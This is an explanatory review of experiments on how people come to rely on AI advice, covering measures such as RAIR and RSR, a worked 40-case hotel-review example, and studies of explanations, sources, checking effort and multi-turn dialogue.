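# How repeated and multi-turn AI explanations affect calibrated reliance on AI advice

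## Calibrated reliance and how it is measured

Calibrated reliance on AI advice, which many papers call "appropriate reliance", means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The idea comes from research on AI-assisted decisions, in which a computer system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Radiologists use such systems to read scans, lenders use them to assess loan applications, and someone who asks a chatbot about a rash is in a similar position. The system and the person often make different mistakes, so a person who could tell the system's good answers from its bad ones would do better than either does alone. Researchers have mostly tried to help people do this by having the AI explain its answers, expecting that people would notice when the reasons were poor. Many experiments since about 2020 have tested that expectation, with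 mixed results.

A traveller reads an enthusiastic hotel review and believes that a real guest wrote it. An AI tool labels the review as fake and highlights the words that most influenced that judgement. The traveller should change their mind if the review is fake and ignore the label if it is real. Accepting wrong AI advice is called overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is called underreliance. The traveller does not know whether the label is correct, and has only the label and the highlighted words to judge by.

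Overreliance can harm even professionals. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, cite lawyers who filed a court brief containing six cases that a language model had made up. Underreliance is harder to notice because the person only misses a gain. It tends to arise when people overrate their own ability or have seen the system err before. Experimenters have also measured it less often. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), 13 reported a measure of overreliance and 8 a measure of underreliance.

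An explanation could in principle reduce both errors, as Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) describe in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Nearly half of those 22 studies use this paper's measures. Reasons that conflict with something a person knows about the task can show them that an answer is wrong. Reasons that point to a pattern the person had missed can teach them enough to accept a right answer they would otherwise have refused. But people may also take the mere presence of reasons as a sign of competence and accept wrong advice more readily.

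No explanation can make every error detectable. Some AI errors follow a pattern that a person could learn to spot, and others are random. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if all of them were random, the best policy would be to always follow whichever is right more often, the person or the AI. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that when an explanation is derived from the case and the AI's answer, an ideal reasoner who has both, and knows how reliable the person and the AI are, could work out everything in it unaided. Explanations can help only because real people are short of time, knowledge or attention, and only an experiment can show whether a particular format (a confidence score, a heat map, similar cases, a written rationale, a dialogue) helps with those shortages.

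### Reliance and trust

Reliance is what a person does with the advice, while trust is what they say or feel about the AI's dependability. The two usually go together, but in an example from Schemmer and colleagues, a bank client may distrust the adviser and still decide that the advice is the best option available. A client who trusts the adviser in general may also reject one piece of advice. People also follow systems for reasons that have little to do with trust, such as saving time or reducing their workload.

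The distinction between trust and reliance matters because much of the research measures only trust. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) examined six studies of AI advice in risky or uncertain settings. Only one, by Klingbeil and colleagues in 2024, deliberately introduced AI errors and then observed behaviour. Participants lowered their trust ratings after the errors but reduced their reliance by less. One study is weak evidence for a general rule, but a radiology experiment cited in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) also found a difference between ratings and behaviour. Radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as AI advice, but the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance.

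Some studies use "reliance" to mean an attitude. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a graphical dashboard with a chatbot for industrial tasks, measures "intended reliance", meaning participants' stated willingness to rely on the system in later tasks. This measure doesn't show whether participants would follow a wrong recommendation.

### Three kinds of repetition

People can meet explanations repeatedly in three ways, and each could affect reliance through a different mechanism.

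A multi-turn explanation spans several exchanges about one case. The traveller asks why the tool rated the review as untrustworthy, gets an answer, objects, and asks what would have changed the verdict. The extra turns can bring out information about the review, but they also give a fluent system more opportunities to persuade. According to *Annie, Are You Okay?*, earlier work suggests that conversation can improve calibrated reliance compared with a fixed explanation, but can also produce overreliance when the AI is wrong. Most research still examines a single turn, according to the same paper.

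Explanations can also recur over many cases in one session, as when the traveller checks forty reviews in an evening and sees highlighted words in each. The person may learn where the AI tends to fail, or learn the task itself, but may also grow tired and stop reading the highlights.

When sessions are repeated days or weeks apart, people may also forget earlier sessions and form habits. There may also be carry-over, meaning that earlier advice or explanations affect later decisions, made with or without the AI. For example, a traveller who has used the tool for a month might have become better at spotting fake reviews or might have stopped trying to spot them.

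In almost every experiment in this field, participants judge a series of cases, such as ten, sixteen or fifty, but the researchers average over all of them and so don't test the effect of repetition. To test it, a study has to compare early cases with late ones, or people with different amounts of exposure. Raees and Papangelis found that most of the studies they reviewed measure reliance separately for each interaction, and they list how reliance develops over time among the research gaps.

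### The two-stage design

In most experiments, each person answers a question twice, once alone and once with the AI's advice. This procedure, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system, comes from older research on human advisers. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, and 20 of them use some version of it.

In a trial from Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), *More Isn't Always Better*, the participant reads a short profile from old US census data, including age, education, occupation and weekly working hours. The participant predicts whether the person described earned more than $50,000 a year and rates their own confidence on a seven-point scale. They then see the AI's prediction and a written rationale. The program asks which features the rationale mentioned, to check that the participant has read it. Finally, the participant keeps or changes their prediction and rates their confidence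 again.

The experiment's 348 participants, recruited on a crowdsourcing site, each worked through 50 cases of this or a similar task. Simple decision trees, each right in 70 percent of cases, made the predictions, and OpenAI's language model GPT-4o turned the trees' most influential features into sentences. The experiment tested whether people do better with one, three or five AI advisers. Everyone received explanations, so the study did not test the effect of explanations, and it did not test the effect of repeating them either.

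Researchers need to record a person's answer before showing them the AI's advice, because the final answer alone does not show whether the advice changed it. For example, a traveller who agrees with the AI that a genuine review is fake may have thought so already.

### Four measures of reliance

Two of the common measures describe how much people rely on the AI, whether or not it is right:

Agreement fraction = final answers that match the AI's advice ÷ all final answers

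Switch fraction = initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer ÷ all initial disagreements

The other two measures come from Schemmer and colleagues and take correctness into account. Relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative positive self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the person was initially right and the AI was wrong.

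RAIR = cases in which the person switches to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases with the person first wrong and the AI right

RSR = cases in which the person keeps their own right answer ÷ all cases with the person first right and the AI wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a person with perfectly calibrated reliance would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues expect nobody to achieve this in practice, since random errors give people nothing to detect. They keep the two measures separate because accepting a right correction requires learning something new about the case, while resisting a wrong one requires finding a fault in the advice, and these may call for different abilities.

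### A worked example with 40 cases

Suppose the traveller judges 40 reviews, and the AI is right about 30 of them. Before any advice, the traveller and the AI agree on 28 reviews, and they are both right on 22 of these and both wrong on 6. Only the AI is right on 8 reviews, and only the traveller is right on 4. Without advice, the traveller would therefore score 26 out of 40.

With explanation format A, the traveller switches to the AI's answer in 6 of the 8 cases where only the AI is right, and keeps the right answer in 1 of the 4 cases where only the AI is wrong. With format B, the traveller switches in 4 of the 8 and keeps the right answer in 3 of the 4. The table sorts all 40 cases by the eight possible combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) sets out these combinations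 and the competing ways of classifying them.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Classified without the first answer | Classified with the first answer | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance | left out | 6 | 6 |
| wrong | wrong | right | calibrated | left out | 0 | 0 |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance | underreliance | 2 | 4 |
| wrong | right | right | calibrated | right switch (RAIR) | 6 | 4 |
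| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance | overreliance | 3 | 1 |
| right | wrong | right | calibrated | right answer kept (RSR) | 1 | 3 |
| right | right | wrong | underreliance | left out | 0 | 0 |
| right | right | right | calibrated | left out | 22 | 22 |

The measures follow from these counts.

| Measure | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 37/40 = 0.93 | 33/40 = 0.83 |
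| Switch fraction | 9/12 = 0.75 | 5/12 = 0.42 |
| RAIR | 6/8 = 0.75 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| RSR | 1/4 = 0.25 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Final accuracy | 29/40 | 29/40 |

Both formats end at 29 correct answers, three more than the traveller alone and one fewer than the traveller would get by accepting every label unread. The formats look equivalent if a study reports only accuracy. With format A, however, the traveller switches in three quarters of the disagreements whether the AI is right (6 of 8) or wrong (3 of 4), so the explanation has not helped them tell the two apart. With format B, the traveller switches in half of the cases where the AI is right and a quarter of those where it is wrong. They are somewhat able to tell good advice from bad, but lose the benefit by switching too rarely overall.

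As long as people leave the agreed cases alone, RAIR and RSR determine accuracy exactly. The number of right final answers is 22 + 8 × RAIR + 4 × RSR. Schemmer and colleagues derive from the same reasoning a condition for doing better than the AI alone:

RSR × (cases with only the person right) > (1 − RAIR) × (cases with only the AI right)

The left side is the number of AI errors the person avoids, and the right side is the number of times they reject good advice. Format A gives 1 against 2 and format B gives 3 against 4, so both fail by one case. A format that combined A's RAIR with B's RSR would give 3 against 2 and bring the traveller's score to 31. When the person is more accurate than the AI, this condition is too weak. They must also beat their own unaided score, which requires gaining more from right switches than they lose from wrong ones. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term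 "appropriate reliance" for results that beat both the person and the AI, so neither format would qualify.

### The measures in use

For their own experiment, which used the traveller's problem, Schemmer and colleagues recruited 200 people online with no professional training in the task and analysed the answers of 199. Each participant judged 16 hotel reviews in the two-stage design. The AI was a support vector machine, an older and fairly simple kind of text classifier. It was right on 86 percent of reviews in general, but the researchers picked the 16 so that it was wrong on half of them. One group saw only the AI's label, while the other also saw highlighted words, with colours showing how strongly each word counted for or against the label.

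With highlights, RAIR rose from 30 to 39 percent, while RSR went from 72 to 69 percent, a difference well within chance. The paper concludes that the highlights reduced underreliance without increasing overreliance, and that participants were already good at recognising wrong advice. The second conclusion looks doubtful when RAIR and RSR are compared. Without highlights, people switched to right advice in 30 percent of cases and to wrong advice in 28 percent, so the high RSR seems to reflect a general reluctance to switch. With highlights, the rates were 39 and 31 percent, which suggests a modest ability to tell right advice from wrong.

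The evidence for even this modest gain is weak. The increase in RAIR was at the conventional threshold of significance (p = 0.05) and was not significant in the fuller statistical model. Final accuracy was 54 percent without highlights and 56 percent with them, only slightly better than guessing. The study tested explanations but not repetition, and few people would keep using an adviser that is wrong half the time.

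### Other outcomes

Final accuracy is the most common outcome measure, reported in 16 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis. Some studies also report accuracy on only the cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. In the 40-case example, this figure is 7 out of 12 for both formats, so, like overall accuracy, it doesn't show the difference between them.

Confidence ratings measure how sure people are of their own answer before and after the advice. Tsuchiya and Baba found that confidence rose after advice in most conditions, regardless of how many AIs gave it. Such a rise is desirable only if accuracy rises too. In the hotel-review experiment, explanations increased the gain in confidence according to the text, but in the table of averages the gain is larger in the group without explanations.

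Trust questionnaires ask for agreement with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI". Their scores can miss changes in reliance. In the hotel-review study, highlighting words left average trust almost unchanged, at 4.4 on a seven-point scale against 4.45 without highlights, although RAIR went up. Participants who reported more trust had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR. They accepted more correct advice and more incorrect advice, so raising trust alone should not be expected to improve calibration.

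Numerical estimates call for a different measure, since a person can move part of the way towards the AI's figure. Weight of advice expresses how far they move:

Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |AI's estimate − first estimate|

If the traveller guesses that a room costs 200 euros, the AI estimates 300 and the traveller settles on 250, the weight of advice is 0.5. (The appendix of the review by Raees and Papangelis gives the fraction upside down.) Like the switch fraction, the weight of advice measures influence but does not show whether the influence was good. It is also undefined when the person's first guess equals the AI's estimate.

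The outcome most relevant to carry-over is unaided accuracy, or how often people are right once the AI is gone. Schemmer and colleagues suggest having people solve some cases alone before they work with the AI and again later, and treating the improvement as knowledge gained. The same test can also show a loss of knowledge. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance, a failure on a particular occasion, from dependence, a habit of letting the system do what one could do oneself. Dependence can erode skill even if all the advice was correct, and this loss would not be detected by testing people only while they still have the AI's help.

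### Weak points of the measures

RSR often rests on only a few cases per person, because a case counts only if the person was right at first and the AI is wrong. In the hotel-review experiment, 8 of 16 recommendations were wrong and people were right a little over half the time, which leaves roughly four cases each. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) uses the same measures for loan decisions, but the AI is wrong on only three of ten cases, so no participant can have more than three. Even with four cases, someone who keeps the right answer half the time on average can score anywhere from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.25 from chance alone. Tsuchiya and Baba, with 50 cases per person, still report standard deviations of 0.30 to 0.39 between people. Some of that must be real variation in behaviour, but a single participant's RSR is weak evidence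 of how that person behaves, and a null result on RSR is weak evidence unless the study has many participants.

Averaging people's RSR scores can give a different result from pooling their cases. If one person keeps the right answer in 1 of 1 qualifying cases and another in 1 of 4, the mean of their scores is 0.63, while the pooled share is 2 of 5, or 0.40. Someone with no qualifying cases has no RSR.

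Agreement is weak evidence of reliance when the person had already chosen the AI's answer. In the 40-case example, a traveller who ignored the AI would still have an agreement fraction of 0.70. Tsuchiya and Baba had people predict whether defendants would reoffend. Agreement rose significantly, from 0.80 with one AI adviser to 0.85 with five, but switch fraction, RAIR and RSR did not change significantly. They concluded that reliance had not increased.

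The word "overreliance" also covers several different fractions, so percentages from two papers are comparable only if the papers use the same denominator. For format A, counting every final answer that matches a wrong recommendation gives 9 out of 10. The formula in the review by Raees and Papangelis divides harmful switches by all initial disagreements and gives 3 out of 12. One minus RSR gives 3 out of 4. Casolin and colleagues describe an approach from Cabitza and colleagues that uses odds ratios instead. Its index of automation bias compares the odds of abandoning a right answer for wrong advice with the odds of keeping it, and values above 1 mean that the AI does harm in such cases. Format A scores about 3.2 and format B about 0.3.

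Guo and colleagues object to the underlying definition because it judges a decision by whether the AI turned out to be right, when the person could only go by how likely it was to be right. Someone who follows advice that is 95 percent likely to be correct will occasionally follow wrong advice, and the usual measure counts each of those occasions as overreliance. The definition can also give contradictory results. A team that does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone seems to rely on the AI too little, yet most of its errors may come from wrong advice that the person accepted. Format A is such a case, because the traveller scores below the AI and 9 of the 11 errors match its advice.

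Their remedy is to define the level of reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when the two disagree, and then to divide the lost performance into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Suppose an ideal reasoner could have resolved all 12 disagreements from the information on the screen, which is a generous assumption. That reasoner would follow the AI in 8 of the 12 and score 34. With format A the traveller follows it 9 times, and the best possible score at that rate is 33. Of the five answers lost, one is due to following the AI too often and four to following it in the wrong cases. With format B the traveller follows it 5 times and could at best have scored 31, so three answers are lost to following the AI too seldom and two to poor discrimination. Format B's users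 might only need to be told how accurate the AI is, while format A's users need reasons that help them judge the individual review. The method requires researchers to estimate what an ideal reasoner could have known, which is much easier in an invented example than in a real data set.

Deciding first may change how people rely on advice. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people who have already worked through a case are in a different state of mind when they see the advice. Earlier research found that having people commit to an answer first can reduce overreliance. People may also stick to their first answer, which could partly explain why RAIR was so low in the hotel-review study. Outside the laboratory, people often see the AI's answer from the start. Researchers could instead predict each person's first answer from the answers of people who never saw the AI, which would avoid the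 effect of deciding first but provide only an estimate of what that person would have answered.

RAIR could also fall over a session in which people are improving. If explanations teach people something over a series of cases, they will get more first answers right, before seeing the advice on each case. The cases they have learned to solve drop out of the RAIR calculation, and the remaining disagreements are harder. A study of repeated explanations therefore has to track the accuracy of first answers alongside RAIR and RSR.

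Conversation fits the two-stage design least well. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a chat has no single moment when advice arrives. A language model may give arguments for both options or decline to recommend one, and a person may adopt its framing of the problem while rejecting its conclusion. They propose tracking influence turn by turn, checking whether early suggestions anchor later decisions, and recording how often people verify what they read. The loan experiment by He and colleagues uses a simpler method, in which participants make a decision before the AI's advice appears and again after the conversation about it. This allows RAIR and RSR to be calculated, but it treats everything said between the two decisions as one piece of advice.

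## One explanation added to the AI's answer

Many experiments present the AI's answer and explanation together, which makes it hard to tell which one changed a participant's mind. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, revealed them one after the other. Their 27 participants solved visual puzzles from the RAVEN collection. Each puzzle is a grid of shapes with one panel missing, and the solver must work out the grid's rule and pick the missing panel from eight options.

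Participants first answered each puzzle alone and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's answer and could change their own answer and rating. Finally, they saw the explanation and could change both once more. In one block of up to eight puzzles, Anthropic's language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answers and a few lines of written reasoning. In another block, DCNet, a neural network trained on these puzzles, supplied the answers, and the explanation was a heat map of the image regions that most affected its choice.

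The screen showed the AI's past accuracy as about 76 percent. This figure roughly combined DCNet's 87.9 percent accuracy on test puzzles with Claude's 10 right answers out of 16, so it was not a good estimate for either system.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer raised accuracy by almost 13 points (p < 0.001) and barely changed confidence. When the explanation was added, accuracy did not improve further (p = 0.96), but confidence rose by only a fifth of a point (p = 0.01). Nobody in the study saw a puzzle a third time without an explanation, so the third look itself might have made people more confident.

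Cohen and colleagues checked whether opposite effects on right and wrong advice had cancelled out, leaving the average unchanged. They looked at the 206 cases where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. When the AI was right, participants had switched to its answer in 65 percent of cases before the explanation and 62 percent after it. When the AI was wrong, they had the right answer in 34 percent of cases both before and after the explanation. The sample is too small to rule out a considerable effect in either direction.

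These percentages imply that the AI was right in only 108 of the 206 disagreements, or 52 percent, although the screen gave its accuracy as 76 percent. An AI's overall accuracy overstates how far to trust it in a disagreement, because disagreements exclude the easy cases that both the person and the AI get right. Participants seem to have relied mostly on their own confidence instead of the displayed accuracy. They took the AI's answer in 82 percent of disagreements when they had rated their confidence in their first answer 1, and in 36 percent when they had rated it 5.

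### Support formats on two kinds of puzzle

In a second study, Cohen and colleagues gave 100 new participants ten hard RAVEN puzzles each. Twenty people worked without the AI. The other 80 were split into four equal groups, which saw the AI's answer by itself, with Claude's written explanation, with a heat map, or with the probability that DCNet assigned to each of the eight options. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles in every group. Participants answered only once, so the study has no RAIR or RSR and instead reports recovery, the share of wrong AI answers that a participant rejected in favour of the right one.

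People working alone got 24.6 percent right, and the four groups with AI got between 53.5 and 60.5 percent. All four groups did significantly better than people working alone, but they did not differ significantly from one another. Recovery ranged from 16.2 percent with Claude's explanation to 37.5 percent with probabilities, a difference that just missed significance (p = 0.055). Someone who copied every AI answer would have scored 60 percent, about the same as the best group.

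The written explanations came from Claude, while the heat maps and probabilities came from DCNet. The researchers also chose each group's ten puzzles separately so that the AI would get six right. Any difference between formats could therefore come from the model or the puzzles.

A third study gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. ChatGPT-5 supplied all the answers, and six out of ten were again correct. Some participants also saw its explanation, others saw an explanation from human experts, and others saw the probability it stated for each option.

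| Format | Followed right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here the model's own explanation clearly helped. The group that saw it was significantly more accurate than each of the other groups (p < 0.001) and was the only one more accurate than the AI itself. About two thirds of its 24-point gain over the group that saw the answer alone came from following right answers more often, and the rest came from catching wrong ones.

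The evidence on recovery is less reliable. The paper reports a significant overall difference, but it prints the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, so one of the two is probably a copying error. It also reports no tests comparing pairs of formats. Participants recovered from 38 of 80 wrong answers with the explanation and from 22 of 80 without it.

The two tasks also used different kinds of explanation. For the visual puzzles, the researchers asked Claude for the logic behind its best choice. For the LSAT, they asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on each of the four options. LSAT participants therefore apparently saw a comment on the right option even when the AI had picked another, which may be part of why they caught more errors.

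An earlier version of the paper made a stronger claim, describing a "persuasion paradox" in which fluent explanations make people more confident and more reliant without improving their decisions. As a remedy it favoured selective automation, which accepts the AI's answer outright when one option is clearly ahead in probability and leaves other cases to the person. The revised version treats the format differences on the visual puzzles as not significant. It keeps selective automation only as a benchmark, because the 69.5 percent accuracy was calculated from the answers of the 20 people who saw probabilities. Its main conclusion, that the best format depends on the task, is more cautious and fits the results better, but it still rests on two tasks that differed in models and explanations as well as in subject. None of the three studies tested repetition.

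### Explanations, sources and contradictions

A larger experiment shows more clearly how a single explanation affects people's reliance on wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 American adults answer eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw a response from a fictional AI called Theta, which the researchers had prepared in the summer of 2024 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and the search engine Perplexity. The responses varied in whether the answer was right, whether it came with a paragraph of explanation, and whether it came with three links to sources. Every participant saw all eight combinations once, in random order, so the experiment tested the effect of explanations and not of repetition.

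| Theta's response | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages the accuracy on right and wrong answers. When the AI gave no explanation, people agreed more with its wrong answers than with its right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

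Adding an explanation to a right answer raised agreement by 11 points, multiplying the odds of agreement by about 1.8 (p = 0.002). Adding one to a wrong answer raised it by 4.6 points, or by 8.7 points when sources were also present. Averaged over responses with and without sources, agreement rose by about 9 points for right answers and 7 for wrong ones, so the explanations made people follow the AI more but barely helped them tell when they should.

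When Theta gave no explanation, sources raised agreement with its right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with its wrong ones by 10 (p = 0.002 for the difference between the two effects). However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link, and participants opened a source in only 26 percent of the cases that offered one. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked spent about twice as long on the question and answered correctly 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who did not click. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this gap in accuracy may be because more careful participants clicked more often.

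Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the AI answered yes to the question about Brazil and then gave the country's population as 213 million out of 430 million for the continent. Agreement with wrong answers was 83.3 percent when the explanation was consistent and 69.7 percent when it contradicted itself (p = 0.002). It was about 73 percent without any explanation, so a contradiction roughly undid the harm of explaining a wrong answer but did little more. The contradictions were accidental and occurred in only three questions, which may have been easier to doubt for other reasons.

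### The cost of checking

An explanation can expose an error only if the person checks it, and checking takes effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people weigh effort against what they stand to gain, mostly without noticing, when they choose whether to solve the task themselves, check the AI's answer, or follow it unchecked. In their account, an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking the answer take much less effort than solving the task.

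The paper makes the argument in words, but a little algebra brings out a second condition. Take a question with two possible answers, where a right answer is worth b to the person and the AI is right with probability p. Solving the task costs effort s, checking the explanation costs effort c, and suppose that either one always reveals the right answer. Following the AI then yields p × b on average, checking yields b − c, and solving yields b − s. Checking is the best choice when

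c < s and c < (1 − p) × b

Checking an AI's answer is worthwhile only if it takes less effort than solving the problem, and if that effort is worth less than the expected loss from the AI's errors. If the AI is right 80 percent of the time and a right answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If a right answer earns one cent, checking is worth up to a fifth of a cent. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, checking is worth only 2.5 cents of effort even when a right answer earns 50 cents, so people have less reason to check a more accurate AI. Checking is worth even less when there are more than two options, because a person who rejects the AI's answer still has to find the right one.

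Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people recruited online. A simulated AI, usually right 80 percent of the time, told them which of four exits led out of a maze. Its explanation was a coloured line from the start to that exit, which ran through a wall when the AI was wrong. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, the line clearly reduced overreliance compared with the answer alone, by an estimated 1.74 (95 percent credible interval 0.89 to 2.76). In mazes of 10 by 10, which people can solve at a glance, the estimated reduction was 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17), which is no detectable difference. These figures appear to be in log odds, in which case the line cut the odds of accepting a wrong exit in a large maze to less than a fifth of what they were with the answer alone. The interval for the small mazes includes the effect estimated for the large ones, so the evidence that the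 line helped in large mazes is much stronger than the evidence that it made no difference in small ones.

Further studies varied how hard the explanation was to check and how much a right answer paid. When the explanation was a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which people had to trace through the maze step by step, overreliance was no lower than with no explanation. When the explanation was a line that turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. Raising the bonus from one cent to 50 cents per maze also reduced overreliance. Participants gave up more of their pay for the coloured line when the mazes were harder, and more for the line than for written directions. The studies did not test repetition, and the researchers withheld feedback in the main phase to keep people's view of the AI stable.

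The maze is a favourable case because the line contains everything needed to judge the answer. If the line crosses a wall, the AI is wrong. The highlighted words in the hotel-review experiment of Schemmer and colleagues offer no such proof, and deciding whether they point to a fake is about as hard as judging the review itself.

### The account applied to puzzles and facts

The difference between the visual puzzles and the LSAT questions fits reasonably well with the idea that explanations help when checking them takes little effort. To check a written explanation of a RAVEN puzzle, a person has to match its descriptions of the number and position of shapes to the panels, which is much of the work of solving the puzzle. The earlier version of the paper by Cohen and colleagues similarly argued that turning words into spatial patterns takes up working memory. An LSAT question is already an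 argument in words, so readers can compare a short comment on each option directly with the text. The RAVEN puzzles also show that a task being hard is not enough for an explanation to help, since people working alone got only a quarter of them right and had plenty of room to improve.

However, this interpretation was proposed after the results were known, and nobody measured how long checking took in either task. It also does not easily explain the results with expert explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues had suggested that an earlier LSAT experiment by Bansal and colleagues found no reduction in overreliance because its explanations were too hard to follow. The 2026 study took its expert explanations from that experiment. They were at most a couple of sentences per option, so they should have taken about as little effort to check as ChatGPT-5's, yet accuracy with them was 17 points lower.

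Participants could hardly answer Theta's factual questions themselves, since they rarely knew the facts and weren't allowed to search the internet. When an explanation was consistent, they had nothing to check it against. When it contained a contradiction, they could spot it with simple arithmetic, and they agreed with wrong answers less often. When a source was provided, they could check the answer, but this took about an extra minute and most people chose not to do it. These results match the account's predictions.

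This account does not predict that explanations increase agreement with wrong answers. It predicts that when checking takes too much effort, people will follow the AI as often as they would without an explanation, as they did with the written directions in the maze. The increase found by Kim and colleagues must have another cause, most likely that people take the presence of reasons as a sign of competence. In support of this, twenty-eight participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, and one found such answers "too hard to trust". The maze studies were designed to exclude trust as a factor, with a neutral interface and no information about the AI's accuracy, which may be why they did not show the same effect.

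### Evidence one click away

If the cost of checking matters, people should check more when the evidence is already on the screen. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. The open language model Qwen2.5-14B supplied the verdicts, half of them wrong, along with a certainty score. One group got an explanation of the verdict, another an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third only the verdict and score in a sentence. All three could open the two documents behind the verdict with a click, without leaving the page. (Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints this experiment as a thesis chapter, so the two publications count as one result.)

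Almost two thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants accepted 73 percent of the AI's correct verdicts and 36 percent of its wrong ones. Explanations made no significant difference to either figure. Participants accepted 39 percent of wrong verdicts with an explanation of the verdict, 32 percent with an explanation of the certainty, and 36 percent with neither.

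Explanations did not noticeably increase overreliance in this experiment, which limits what can be concluded from the experiment with Theta. But they did partly replace checking. Participants opened all the documents 83 percent of the time without an explanation and about 56 percent of the time with one. The explanations quoted and summarised the documents, so skipping some of them may have been sensible. It would be more dangerous if an explanation misrepresented its evidence.

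The study does not show that the documents reduced overreliance, because every group had them. Participants also had the unusual option of asking for more research, without penalty, instead of using the verdict. The researchers had introduced this option after people in a pilot study read the documents and ignored the AI. Participants may therefore have turned down some wrong verdicts out of general caution, which would also explain why they turned down more than a quarter of the right ones. Like the experiment with Theta, this one did not test repetition.

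### Two opinions from the same AI

An explanation can also show the separate judgements behind an AI's answer. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 240 people in Germany and Austria who had some experience of used cars. Each participant decided whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave an overall verdict on each car, which was right for 75 percent of them. Half of the participants also saw what the model concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone. Half of each group received written explanations. The experiment did not test repetition.

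Explanations increased the share of right decisions by about three percentage points (p = 0.025, one-sided test). The paper calls this share "appropriate reliance", which can make the result sound like better judgement. With explanations, participants followed right advice more often (74.6 percent of cases, against 69.9 percent without), but they did not reject wrong advice more often (37.7 percent against 40.0 percent). Because the AI was right more often than the participants, following it more was enough to raise their score. Even the group with both explanations and split advice got 66.9 percent right, less than the 75 percent they would have got by accepting every verdict.

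Split advice had a similar effect, but its harm was clearer. Participants who saw it followed right advice more often (74.7 versus 69.8 percent, p = 0.004) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.8 versus 41.9 percent, p = 0.04). The effect came from cars on which the photographs and the technical details led to the same conclusion. For these cars, participants rejected 37.5 percent of wrong advice when they saw only the overall advice and 25.0 percent when they also saw that the two judgements agreed. Seeing that the judgements conflicted made almost no difference.

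Participants had no good reason to be reassured by agreement, because both judgements came from the same model and Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether the judgements agreed or not. In ordinary use, agreement might be a better sign of accuracy. Conflict between the two judgements differs from the contradictions in Theta's explanations. The Brazil figures showed that the answer was wrong, while a disagreement between the judgements from the photographs and the technical details showed only that one of them was wrong, and the explanations did not indicate which. Mishra and colleagues point out that their displays described how the AI reached its verdict and added no new evidence about the car. Participants still had to value the car themselves to check the verdict, so the cost account would predict no improvement in catching errors, and none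 appeared.

### The wish to ask more

People who doubt an explanation can ask the AI another question, but the explanation may make them less likely to do so. Kim and colleagues let participants write down a question they would like to ask Theta. Without an explanation, 65 percent wrote a question after a wrong answer and 71 percent after a right one. With an explanation, 28 percent did so in both cases, which suggests that explanations satisfied people about as well when the answer was wrong as when it was right.

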